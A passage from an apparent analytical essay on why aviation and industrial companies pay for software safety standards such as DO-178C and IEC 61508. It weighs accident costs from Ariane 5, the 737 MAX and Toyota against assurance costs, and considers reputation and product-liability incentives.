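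An experiment could in principle separate these causes, and NASA came close to running one. According to NASA's *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification for the Guidance and Control Software* (2013), the Guidance and Control Software project began in 1985 to collect data on software faults, and it later also aimed to observe how effective DO-178B's processes were. The project was the last in a series of reliability studies that ended in 1994, and the team developed some of the software to DO-178B. Twenty years later, Daniels could still find no public experimental data on whether the standard works.

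Graydon and Holloway explain why such data are hard to get. Careful developers may both comply with the standard and write safe software, so a correlation between the two would not show that one causes the other. Accidents are too rare for researchers to compare standards by counting them. Companies keep their defect records confidential, partly because competitors or lawyers might use them. The records are also hard to compare, because one company may log every defect while another logs only those found after unit testing. Experiments need professional engineers, who can rarely give enough time to build anything realistic. A survey is easier to run, but it shows only what people believe about how well MC/DC works.

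The standard could also have benefits that an experiment on good teams would miss. Graydon and Holloway suggest that it may help inexperienced developers learn, keep incompetent ones out, or give certifiers the power to insist on a better design. In each case, most of the benefit would come from companies that would otherwise have done poor work, while the best companies would pay for evidence that changed little in their products.

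Daniels proposed a cheaper experiment. One team would verify existing open-source software to Level D. Another would verify the same software to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Researchers would count the defects found and the effort spent at each stage, producing the first public figures for effort per defect at each level. But because different teams would handle Levels D and C, a difference between those levels might reflect the engineers' skill. The experiment would also not count any errors that DO-178B prevents by making engineers write better requirements before coding.

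Without such results, nobody can say which objectives companies could safely drop. Daniels warns that an industry trying to cut costs might stop doing something that matters and discover the mistake only through an accident. So even a company that doubts the value of MC/DC has a reason to keep paying for it, though how strong a reason depends on what an accident would cost.

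## Accident costs set against assurance costs

One disaster can cost a manufacturer far more than the work meant to prevent it. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, which would pay for almost 600 projects like the Brazilian Level A project, at about $34 million each at American rates. Bernardi and colleagues use a list of such losses to argue for more formal verification. The comparison is fair only if better software assurance could have prevented the accident and the accident caused the quoted loss. The four most often cited cases differ a good deal on both points.

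### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds into its flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traced the loss to the computer that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The computer and its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, which happened once, in 1989. The function had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that both rockets could use the same software.

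The function converted a number related to horizontal speed into an integer. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large to convert. The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error, and it did. The backup ran identical software and had shut down 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

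Engineers had known that such conversions could fail and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed those values could never grow too large. Bernardi and colleagues put the loss at $370 million, though Lions gives no figure.

DO-178B covers aircraft, not rockets, and might not have saved the Ariane 5 flight even if it had been applied. The supplier built the software to its specification. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of that specification, so tests written from the requirements would not have included it. MC/DC would not have helped either, because it tests the conditions within decisions, and the code that failed was a number conversion. The paperwork was not poor either, since the Lions report praised its completeness and traceability.

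Other parts of DO-178B might have caught the fault. Tests must cover abnormal inputs, and a company that reuses software on a different aircraft must reassess it for the new conditions. But the surest protection would have been a realistic system test. Lions found that feeding the real unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the failure. The project team had planned to include the unit in its full flight simulations, but decided in 1992 to use a software substitute. Lions recommended that future reviews examine the substance of the arguments instead of checking that someone had done the verification.

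Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had a similar problem in December 2019. Its software read the time from the launch rocket before the rocket had reset its clock for the mission, because nobody had written a requirement to wait for the final countdown. The capsule's clock was 11 hours ahead, its thrusters burned too much fuel, and the capsule never reached the space station. Bernardi and colleagues report that NASA's inspector general estimated the cost of the failed mission at nearly $410 million.

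### The A400M crash

An Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on 9 May 2015 during a pre-delivery test flight, killing four of the six people on board. Soon after take-off, three of its four engines stopped responding properly to the pilots' power commands. The engine computers lacked calibration data needed to interpret torque readings, apparently because someone had accidentally erased the data while installing software on the ground. Airbus blamed a quality problem in final assembly, not a design fault.

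DO-178C requires a company to verify that data files of this kind are correct and complete. However, it governs development and cannot prevent a technician from damaging a correct file in the factory. The software could have protected the crew by checking for the data and warning them before take-off, but, as with Ariane, someone first had to foresee the situation and write the requirement.

The A400M crash shows how missing data can disable several engines at once, but its cost is hard to estimate. The large charges Airbus took on the aircraft over many years also cover delays and technical problems, so they can't be used to isolate a figure for the crash to compare with assurance costs.

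### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly as the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died.

The MCAS code met its requirements, and Bernardi and colleagues describe the fault as "not a coding error per se". Boeing's safety analyses had underestimated the danger, and the design let one faulty sensor control the aircraft's pitch. DO-178C takes the system requirements and the hazard assessment as its starting point, while separate guidance, ARP4754A, covers how to produce them. Treating MCAS as Level A would have produced better evidence that the software met its requirements, but it would not in itself have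 changed the design's reliance on one sensor. A sound hazard assessment could have prevented the crashes by leading Boeing to require that MCAS compare two sensors.

The loss is the best documented of the four. When Boeing published its 2019 results, FreightWaves' *MAX grounding pushes Boeing to $1 billion fourth-quarter loss* put the charges so far at $18.6 billion. That total appears to include $4 billion of production costs that Boeing still expected to incur. Boeing raised some items during 2020 and added others, which gives this tally:

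| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines, after $0.5 billion from insurers | 8.8 |
| Higher cost of building 737s | 6.3 |
| Running the factory at abnormally low rates, including costs still expected | 5.0 |
| Criminal penalty and payments to victims' families | 0.74 |
| Storage, pilot training, software updates and similar costs | 0.74 |
| Total | 21.6 |

The $6.3 billion is inferred by subtracting compensation and the expected $4 billion from the $18.6 billion. Boeing did provide much of the compensation through payments and price cuts. Its *Liabilities, Commitments And Contingencies* shows that the amount still owed to customers fell from $5.5 billion to $2.9 billion during 2021.

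The total leaves out lost sales. Boeing delivered 580 of its 737s in 2018, 127 in 2019 and 43 in 2020, but the pandemic makes it impossible to say how many of the later lost sales the crashes caused. The total covers two crashes and a grounding of about 20 months, so an accident that did not ground the fleet would cost much less.

Even so, the MAX losses support the claim that one failure can cost more than decades of verification. Boeing's commercial aircraft division spent $2.2 billion on research and development in 2018, so the losses equal almost ten years of that budget. If software verification took a quarter of the budget, which is an assumption and probably too high, the losses equal about 40 years of verification spending.

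### Toyota's unintended acceleration

Toyota paid its $1.2 billion penalty for misleading the public and the regulator about floor mats and sticky pedals, so the penalty is a poor example of what bad code costs. Bernardi and colleagues still include it in their list of software losses, and Ganssle bases his cost per line for Toyota's code on it.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York sets out the facts in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. A badly fitted floor mat could trap the accelerator, and this killed a family of four in a Lexus near San Diego in August 2009. Separately, a plastic part in some pedals could make them stick. Toyota recalled eight models and announced that it had fixed the root cause, although its own tests showed that models it had not recalled were just as prone to trapped pedals. It also cancelled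 a planned change to the sticky pedals and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing, to hide it from the regulator. The penalty was part of a deferred prosecution agreement that Toyota's board had authorised (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014).

Software may still have contributed to some crashes. Experts who examined the throttle software for a 2013 court case found that a single corrupted bit in memory could disable safety mechanisms without triggering a warning. They also found more than 80,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that a software error caused the acceleration, but the evidence they describe shows only that one could have. Earlier investigations by NASA and the US road safety regulator had pointed to pedals and floor mats.

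Following IEC 61508 would probably have removed some of these weaknesses, since it requires a company to look for single points of failure and justify its testing. The car industry's version, ISO 26262, appeared only in 2011, after Toyota had built the cars in question. But neither standard would have freed a trapped pedal, and Toyota would have faced the same charge even if its software had been perfect.

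### The break-even calculation

None of the four cases gives a clean price for an accident that DO-178C or IEC 61508 would certainly have prevented. The MAX losses are still useful as a guide to what such an accident could cost, because airlines would want compensation for a grounding whether the fault lay in the code or in the requirements. A company can then work out how much its assurance work has to reduce the risk:

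required reduction in the chance of an accident = assurance cost per line × lines of code / cost of the accident

If assurance adds $100 a line to a million lines of code, it costs $100 million. If an accident costs $20 billion, the assurance pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one accident over the fleet's life by 0.5 percentage points ($100 million / $20 billion = 0.005), for example from 1% to 0.5%. The $100 figure is reasonable for Level A. The Brazilian project cost about $200 a line, and if safety work added 77% to the cost of an ordinary project, about $87 of the $200 was assurance.

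The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Case | Assurance cost | Cost of accident | Required reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $100 million | $20 billion | 0.5 |
| Assurance at $50 a line | $50 million | $20 billion | 0.25 |
| Assurance at $300 a line | $300 million | $20 billion | 1.5 |
| 170,000 lines, as in Brazil | $17 million | $20 billion | 0.085 |
| 6.5 million lines, as quoted for the 787 | $650 million | $20 billion | 3.25 |
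| Accident 15 years later, discounted at 7% a year | $100 million | $7.2 billion | 1.4 |
| Accident without a grounding (assumed cost) | $100 million | $1 billion | 10 |
| Loss the size of Ariane 5 flight 501 | $100 million | $370 million | 27 |

Whether assurance pays for itself depends mostly on the cost of the accident. If the potential loss is as large as the MAX's, assurance has to reduce risk only slightly to justify its cost, but for a loss like Ariane's it would have to remove more than a quarter of all possible risk. A narrower safeguard could still have paid for itself on Ariane. At an invented cost of $5 million, the missing system test would have needed to lower the chance of losing the rocket by only about 1.4 percentage points.

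A company cannot lower a risk by 0.5 percentage points if the risk is already smaller than that. The benefit of each improvement shrinks as the software becomes more reliable. Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft flies 10⁷ hours in its lifetime, so if a dangerous software failure occurs once in 10⁸ hours, the fleet can expect 0.1 accidents. Making the software ten times as reliable prevents 0.09 accidents, worth $1.8 billion at $20 billion per accident. A second tenfold improvement prevents 0.009 accidents, worth $180 million. A third is worth only $18 million, so it would not justify another $100 million of work.

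For a fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying the same hours each, each of these benefits is 50 times as large, and the third improvement is worth $900 million. The software costs the same to verify however many aircraft carry it. Verification that costs $100 million adds $1 million per aircraft in the small fleet and $20,000 in the large one. A maker of popular airliners therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for verification than a maker of specialised aircraft.

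Companies can also apply the formula to a single step in the standard, such as the move from Level B to Level A. On the Rockwell Collins chart, Level A costs $33 to $208 more per line than Level B. For a million lines and a $20 billion accident, the extra work would have to lower the risk by about 0.17 to 1.0 percentage points to break even. If the disputed C-130J analysis was right that Level A code had no fewer errors than Level B code, the extra work might not reduce the risk at all.

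Nobody has measured these reductions. A company can use the formula to calculate how effective assurance must be to justify its cost, but it still has to judge whether assurance is that effective. In the base case, the required effectiveness is so low that even a sceptic could reasonably pay for assurance.

### Why a company may still spend too little

In the base case, a company that skips the assurance saves $100 million and adds 0.5 percentage points to its accident risk. If 200 companies did this, about 199 would save $100 million each without an extra accident, and the other would have a disaster that cancelled out the combined savings of all 200. A manager who compared their records would find that skipping the work had almost always paid off.

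Accident costs also arrive late. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, seven years before the first crash, and still owed customers $2.4 billion in March 2022, according to *Commitments and Contingencies (Schedule of 737 Max Liability)*. Executives' rewards came sooner. Boeing's *2022 Annual Report* states that stock options granted up to January 2014 vested over three years, so a manager who received options at the launch could have exercised them all by 2014.

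Those old options remained valuable even after the crashes. Executives and other holders gained $249 million by exercising options between 2020 and 2022. In 2022, they paid an average of about $76 per share and gained about $113, so most of the options exercised that year probably dated from before 2014. People with recent awards fared worse. Performance shares granted in 2019 and cash awards granted in 2020, both measured over three years, paid nothing, though the pandemic also hurt the company's results. Pay tied to three-year results gives managers little reason to worry about an accident that is likely to happen after they leave.

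In 2007 Toyota persuaded the regulator to accept a recall of 55,000 floor mats and no vehicles, and employees boasted of avoiding more than $100 million in "unnecessary costs". Toyota later paid $1.2 billion, plus more than $66 million in civil penalties. Counting only these payments, saving $100 million was worth the risk if the chance of being caught was below about 8%. Toyota also revised its design rules in 2007 to leave more space between the pedal and the floor, but applied them only when it fully redesigned a model, every three to five years. The Lexus in the San Diego crash did not meet the new rules.

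Finally, other people bear part of the loss. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use to weigh safety rules, the 346 deaths on the MAX amount to about $3.5 billion. Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors provided another $500 million for the families, or about $1.4 million per victim. Lawsuits can make a company pay more of the loss, and a damaged reputation can add to its costs, but it may still not pay the whole amount. If it expects to bear only half, the required reduction in the base case doubles to 1 percentage point.

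The gap is widest for small suppliers. Suppose a company worth $50 million writes 100,000 lines of flight software, and assurance would cost it $10 million. If an accident would cost everyone affected a total of $20 billion, assurance is worth its cost to them as a group if it lowers the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points. The supplier can lose no more than the $50 million it is worth, so assurance is worth its cost to the supplier only if it lowers the risk by at least 20 percentage points.

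## The reputation explanation

According to the reputation explanation, companies accepted DO-178B and DO-178C to protect passengers' trust in the safety of flying. After a crash, a company pays for fines, compensation and repairs, and it may also lose sales, because people buy air tickets only if they expect to survive the flight. Crashes happen in public, and investigators usually establish who was at fault. Nervous travellers may also stop flying altogether, which hurts even manufacturers whose aircraft did not crash. Each company would then have a reason to accept an expensive rule, provided its competitors had to follow it too.

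People in the industry have long made this argument. Lederer (1989), in *The Devil’s Advocate*, told a safety conference that airlines had to maintain their level of safety despite economic pressure if they wanted to keep public confidence. The press adds to this incentive to stay safe by covering crashes out of proportion to the number of deaths. Brookings (2016) gives the example of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people in July 1996, a year when about 800 people died on American roads every week.

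By the early 1990s, the fatal accident rate of US airlines had stopped falling, while forecasters expected traffic to double within 15 to 20 years. At the same accident rate, crashes would double too. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, reports that the industry feared the public's reaction to the extra crashes. Button, an economist at George Mason University, describes a similar warning from Boeing. Because the public pays more attention to the number of crashes than to the rate, the industry needed to keep that number constant. That meant halving the accident rate, which no company could do alone.

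### Perrow's account and Downer's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main thesis was that some technologies will have disasters however carefully people run them. Ohio University's *Book Review* attributes this to two features of those technologies. Several small failures can combine in ways nobody expected, and trouble in one part spreads to others before the operators understand it.

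Perrow thought aviation was unusually well placed to overcome such problems. Airlines' profits depend on safety, because passengers can choose another carrier or stay at home. Crash victims die at once and in public, whereas someone who falls ill 20 years after a chemical leak may never find out which factory was responsible. Some crash victims are also influential. Pilots can report near-accidents confidentially, so the industry also learns from mistakes that killed nobody.

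But wanting a safe aircraft doesn't tell a manufacturer how to build one. The owner of a nuclear reactor also has every reason to avoid a meltdown. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) argues that tests and calculations cannot establish the reliability that regulators require of either jetliners or reactors. Engineers get around the limits of testing by combining test results with redundancy. If each of two computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, but only if the failures are independent, which they were not for the two identical units on Ariane 5.

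Downer attributes the reliability of jetliners mainly to experience in service. Manufacturers correct faults found in earlier aircraft, and they keep new designs similar enough that most of those lessons still apply. Airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, so the lessons accumulate quickly. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, too few to benefit in the same way. Downer concludes in *Rational Accidents* that these practices transfer poorly to other technologies.

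If he is right, a reputation for safety depends less on DO-178C than on a long history of cautious design. Fear of losing passengers could still explain why manufacturers accepted that caution, even though it meant giving up some improvements. It doesn't explain as well why they paid for MC/DC, since few passengers have heard of it.

### What crashes do to airlines' value

Economists have used event studies to try to measure the penalty for a crash. These studies compare the change in a company's share price with the change expected from the market's movement. Suppose an airline's shares normally move in line with the market but, after a crash, fall 3% on a day when the market falls 1%. The other 2 percentage points are the estimated effect of the crash. That estimate includes every cost investors expect, so researchers still have to separate lost trust from lawsuits, insurance and new regulation.

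Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared crashes according to whether the airline was to blame. *The Flight from Equity* (Cato Institute, 1988) describes an early version of their study, which covered 56 fatal crashes of US airlines between 1964 and 1979. Airlines lost an average of 2.4% of their value, or $7.3 million, after the 31 crashes caused by pilot error, but their shares did not react to the other 25. Since those 25 crashes also destroyed aircraft and killed passengers, insurance must have covered most of the direct costs. Mitchell and Maloney attributed 34% of the loss after pilot error to higher insurance premiums. That leaves about $4.8 million for lost business and goodwill, which they inferred without observing passengers' behavior.

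Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, measured passengers' response directly by comparing traffic after a crash with the traffic expected without one. They found little or no effect for crashes before 1978, when the US government still controlled fares and routes, and weak signs of an effect for later crashes. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers*, put the estimated loss at 10% to 15% of one month's traffic.

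The fall in share value that Borenstein and Zimmerman found was statistically significant but averaged only about $4.5 million, or $45,000 per death for a crash that killed 100 people. They considered this small beside the full cost of an accident to society. Scheraga and Ornstein are more sceptical in *Market forces and airline safety*. They found large movements in airline shares after accidents but attributed them to investors who treat the shares as short-term bets, and concluded that the market gives airlines no direct motive to be safer.

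An airline would also struggle to profit from being safer than its rivals. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, points out that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although simple economic models suggest that some should offer more safety than others. Passengers cannot see the difference, so companies stay close to the average. At the worldwide rate for 2018, about one fatal accident per 3 million flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would average one every six years. Its chance of getting through five years without one is about 43%. An airline twice as safe has a 66% chance, so a clean five-year record is weak evidence of which airline is safer.

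### What crashes do to aircraft manufacturers

When a crash is their fault, aircraft manufacturers seem to lose more than airlines do. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied 76 crashes between 1966 and 1981 of aircraft types that were still in production. In the 19 that raised doubts about the aircraft itself, the manufacturer lost an average of 3.8% of its value, or $21.3 million. Chalk tried to separate the effects of regulation and lawsuits and concluded that they could not explain the whole loss.

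Chance and Ferris, whose study the Cato Institute also describes, found no significant effect on manufacturers, but they did not sort crashes by fault. If the 19 crashes in Chalk's sample each lowered the manufacturer's share price by 3.8% and the other 57 had no effect, the average drop would be just under 1%, which is easy to miss among a share's ordinary daily movements.

| Study | Crashes | Effect on the company's value |
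|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and Maloney, early version | 31 caused by pilot error | Airline lost 2.4%, or $7.3 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney, early version | 25 not the airline's fault | No reaction |
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | Airline crashes before and after 1978 | Airline lost about $4.5 million |
| Chalk | 19 with the aircraft in question | Manufacturer lost 3.8%, or $21.3 million |

Prices have roughly tripled since the early 1980s, so Chalk's average is worth about $60 million today. At that figure, the $100 million of assurance in the previous section's break-even example would lose money even if it were certain to prevent a crash. The assurance is easier to justify if the loss grows with the company's value. For a manufacturer worth $100 billion, a 3.8% loss is $3.8 billion, so the same assurance would have to lower the chance of a crash by only 2.6 percentage points to break even.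 Both calculations use the whole loss, including lawsuits and regulation, so the motive from reputation alone is weaker.

These studies also cover an industry that was already regulated, and most of the crashes happened before the first DO-178 appeared in 1982. None of the averages describes accidents caused by software.

Passengers do not seem to avoid an aircraft type for long after a crash. In May 1979, a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing more than 270 people. Barnett and Lofaso (1983) used airlines' market shares to estimate how many travellers had switched to other aircraft types, correcting for other changes that would distort a before-and-after comparison. They could detect no resistance to flying the DC-10 less than a year after the crash.

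Boeing's shares lost about 11% in the two trading days after the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, roughly three times Chalk's average. Investors were reacting to the prospect of a grounding, compensation and lawsuits as well as to lost trust. It is also hard to tell from the MAX crashes how passengers respond, because regulators grounded the aircraft within days, before anyone had the chance to avoid it, and it returned to service during the pandemic.

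Airlines did not abandon the Boeing 737 MAX. In June 2019, while the fleet was still grounded, the owner of British Airways announced that it planned to buy 200 of the aircraft. A large discount may explain this better than confidence in Boeing does. An airline that wanted to switch to Airbus would also have had to wait years for delivery.

If reputation were enough to make a manufacturer careful, Boeing should have been most careful after these crashes. But in January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls it an ominous anomaly when a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error endangers a flight. The blowout shows that basic errors can go uncorrected even after severe damage to a company's reputation, though one failure doesn't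 show that Boeing ignored its reputation.

### Whether one company's crash hurts the others

Manufacturers share an interest in a common rule only if a crash hurts them all. In an example with invented figures, each of five manufacturers can spend $30 million on assurance to lower its expected number of crashes by 0.1.

| | Crash puts people off flying | Crash sends customers to rivals |
|---|---|---|
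| Loss to the manufacturer at fault | $200 million | $400 million |
| Effect on each of the other four | Loses $200 million | Gains $50 million |
| Benefit to a manufacturer that acts alone | $20 million | $40 million |
| Benefit to each manufacturer if all five act | $100 million | $20 million |

If a crash puts people off flying, a manufacturer that pays for assurance alone spends $30 million to gain $20 million, so it does nothing. If all five manufacturers pay, each gains $100 million, so they should all welcome a rule that binds everyone. If customers instead switch to rivals after a crash, each manufacturer has reason to pay for assurance without a rule. A common rule would also prevent the rivals' crashes from which each would have gained, so each would spend $30 million for a benefit of $20 million and should oppose the rule.

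The British de Havilland Comet, the first jetliner in commercial service, fits the second column. It was five years ahead of its competitors when a series of crashes led to its grounding in the 1950s. According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), other models, mainly the Boeing 707, had overtaken the Comet by the time its problems were fixed, and the British aircraft industry never recovered. Travellers did not give up on jets. De Havilland lost its market to rivals, though perhaps more because of the delay than because of fear of its aircraft.

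The industry's worry about rising numbers of crashes fits the first column better. A single crash may send customers elsewhere, while a run of crashes involving different manufacturers' aircraft could make flying itself seem dangerous. That worry dates from the 1990s, so it may explain why companies continued to accept DO-178B, but not why they accepted the first version in 1982.

### Suppliers that passengers have never heard of

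Much of the software covered by DO-178C comes from companies whose names never appear on an aircraft or a ticket. Few passengers could name the company that made the sensor involved in the 737 MAX crashes. If reputation depended only on public blame, these suppliers would have little to protect.

Akyildirim and colleagues report that suppliers' share prices fall anyway. They studied makers of engines and engine components after 610 accidents between 1995 and 2019, in which 12,692 people died. The companies' shares lost an average of 1.64% more than the market in one day, although in most cases there was no evidence that the engines were at fault. A few companies account for much of the average, including BAE Systems, with a fall of 9.16%, and Honeywell, with 2.84%.

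There are reasons to doubt this result, which conflicts with Mitchell and Maloney's finding that blameless airlines lost nothing. The companies' shortfall against the market after six months is over 6.5% in one part of the paper and over 5% in another. The paper also states that most engine makers showed no harm on the day after an accident. The longer-term losses are especially hard to interpret because the periods after the accidents overlap. United Technologies engines were involved in 160 of the accidents, or one every 55 days, so the six months after one accident would typically include three more.

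Suppliers probably have more to fear from their customers than from the public. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers know who made each component and can choose another company for the next aircraft. But dangerous software failures are so rare that most suppliers have had none, so the manufacturer has to judge them by how they work. A record of successful Level A projects is one of the few things it can check.

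The same applies to suppliers under IEC 61508, who face even less public pressure. A refinery explosion may kill people nearby who never bought anything from it, and it gives drivers no reason to think the refinery's petrol is more dangerous. Harm to such third parties does little to reduce demand, even when everyone knows who was to blame. The company that made the refinery's safety controller is even less visible to the public.

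Plant engineers do know who made the controller, but they learn little about the controller's safety from experience. A SIL 2 function needed once a year should fail less than once a century, so they rely on the controller's certificate instead. False trips are far easier to notice, because each one stops production. A supplier that cared only about its reputation with customers would work harder to prevent false trips than to prevent the rare failure that kills someone.

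## The liability explanation

According to the liability explanation, companies accepted DO-178C and IEC 61508 to protect themselves in court. People who live near a refinery cannot punish the maker of its safety controller by buying from someone else, but they can sue after an accident. The maker can then argue that it followed a respected standard, as a careful company would, instead of having to explain why it ignored one.

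### How a standard becomes evidence

Suppose the ground spoilers from the earlier example rise in flight because a programmer wrote "or" where the requirement had "and". The aircraft crashes, and a passenger's family sues the software's maker for negligence, claiming it did not take reasonable care. The court must decide what a careful maker would have done, but few judges or jurors know anything about flight software. A published standard gives them something to compare the maker's work against. If the maker skipped a test that DO-178C requires and that would have exposed the fault, the family's expert witness will say so. The maker's own expert can cite the same standard in its defense if the maker ran every test and kept the records.

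This changes the maker's incentives. In an example with invented figures, the chance of a crash over the fleet's life is 1%, and the damages would be $500 million.

| | No standard exists | Standard exists, maker ignores it | Standard exists, maker follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the maker loses in court | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Expected damages | $2.5 million | $4 million | $1 million |

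Publishing the standard costs the careless maker $1.5 million and saves the careful one the same amount. Following the standard therefore lowers a maker's damages by $3 million, even if it does nothing to prevent the crash. Liability could lead companies to adopt a standard whether or not it works. But $3 million is less than a fifth of the $17 million the break-even table gives for assurance on a project the size of the Brazilian one.

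Compliance protects the maker less if the family claims that the product was defective. Under American strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product no matter how careful it was. Evidence of compliance may persuade a jury that a design was reasonable, but it is little help against proof that the code did the opposite of what was required.

The records can also hurt the company that keeps them. *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* (Peterman, 1994), which argues the case of light-aircraft makers, describes how opposing lawyers demanded every note and report on a part, then questioned engineers about remarks written years earlier. An unanswered concern in an old memo could support a claim that the maker had known of a problem and ignored it. Some companies responded by destroying every record they had no legal duty or business reason to keep.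 A company cannot destroy its DO-178C certification evidence, so it has a strong reason to resolve and document every problem a reviewer raises.

### IEC 61508 and the British duty

Benediktsson and colleagues, who did the COCOMO II calculation for IEC 61508, made the legal argument in 2001, soon after the standard appeared. They wrote that following it "may help to absolve the engineer of any charge of negligence" after a disaster. They reasoned that the standard reflects best practice, but they cited no court case in which this argument had worked.

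The argument matters particularly in Britain, where much safety law requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Benediktsson and colleagues describe this as a duty to keep reducing risk where the cost is manageable. British courts have interpreted it to mean that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company may therefore have to buy a second shutoff valve for £300,000 even if it would prevent only £200,000 worth of harm.

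Two features of British law make a recognised standard more useful. A company can break the duty before anyone is hurt, by exposing people to a risk. And if the authorities prosecute, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A certificate and a file of assessments can help it prove this, but they may not be enough, because a plant can meet its required SIL and still have a cheap way to reduce the risk further.

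### What Sikkelee decided

American aircraft makers have tried to use compliance as a much stronger defense against lawsuits. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his light aircraft crashed. His wife sued the engine's maker, Lycoming, for negligence and strict liability, claiming that the engine's design was defective. The FAA had approved that design by granting a type certificate. A trial judge dismissed the design claims because he held that the certificate showed the engine met the legal standard of care.

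In 2016 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It called the type certificate "merely a baseline requirement" and held that having one neither sets nor satisfies the standard of care. The statute describes the FAA's design rules as "minimum standards". Many of the rules are also too narrow or too general to define reasonable care. One requires an ignition system to have at least two igniters, while another requires only that the lubrication system work properly. The court added that no federal appeals court had accepted the makers' argument.

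Lycoming could still use the certificate in two ways. First, a jury can consider it along with other evidence, as the same court did in 1958 when it examined each alleged defect in a Beech aircraft and found that the maker had not been negligent. Second, because major changes need the FAA's approval, a claim fails if the maker could not have made the safer design without breaking federal law. But LexBlog reports that the same court ruled in 2018 that such claims can proceed unless the maker shows that the FAA would have rejected the change, which Lycoming could not show.

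DO-178C is only one way to satisfy the FAA on software, so a company that followed it is unlikely to get more legal protection than the type certificate gives. Makers of certain medical devices have more protection, because Congress barred states from adding safety requirements for those devices to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that this blocks many injury claims. If aircraft makers accepted certification in exchange for that kind of immunity, they got much less than device makers did.

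Even following the FAA's advice can lead to a lawsuit. Peterman describes a company that moved its landing-gear and flap controls to the positions the FAA recommended, and then faced a claim that the new positions had "confused the pilot".

### The 1994 Act as a natural experiment

If fear of lawsuits makes manufacturers careful, reducing that fear should make them less careful. Congress nearly tested this with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. The Act bars most claims against the maker of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats, not in scheduled passenger service, once the aircraft is 18 years old. Each new part has its own 18-year period. A maker loses the protection if it knowingly misled the FAA or withheld required information that bears on the accident.

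Manufacturers had asked for relief because they could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, cites an industry study in which claims and legal costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. In 1987 the three main makers of single-engine aircraft put the cost at $70,000 to $100,000 per new aircraft. Part of the rise in cost per aircraft came from falling sales. According to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), deliveries dropped from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to about 2,500 six years later. Spread over 2,500 aircraft, $210 million is $84,000 each, compared with less than $12,000 each over 18,000 aircraft.

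Most of these claims concerned old aircraft, and a maker could not reduce them by designing a better new one. It could avoid adding to them by building fewer aircraft, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft altogether in the mid-1980s. It started again after the Act passed. GAO's figures show a recovery, though a partial one:

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft shipped per year | 18,000 in 1978, 928 in 1994 | 2,816 in 2000 |
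| Open lawsuits against one major maker | About 900 in the early 1980s | About 80 in 2001 |
| Average price of a new piston-engined aircraft | $162,000 in 1994 | $220,000 in 1999 |

The experts GAO consulted rated the Act the most important cause of the rise in manufacturing, but they also credited the strong economy and schemes for companies to share business jets. They blamed the earlier slump partly on recessions, the cost of flying and competition from other hobbies. Shipments in 2000 were only 16% of the 1978 figure, so lawsuits probably explain only part of the decline. The often-quoted figure of 25,000 new jobs is weaker evidence, because Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA* notes that the manufacturers' association called its own job numbers soft.

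The Act's effect on accidents is more surprising. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a sample of 20,000 light aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Their starting point is that both the maker and the owner can prevent a crash, and that the law divides the loss between them:

maker's gain from a precaution = *s* × loss × reduction in the chance of a crash

owner's gain from a precaution = (1 − *s*) × loss × reduction in the chance of a crash

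Here *s* is the share of the loss that the maker pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crash costs $2 million, the maker pays 80% of it, and avoiding night flights lowers the chance of a crash by 0.1 percentage points. Avoiding night flights is then worth $400 to the owner, or $2,000 if the owner can no longer sue.

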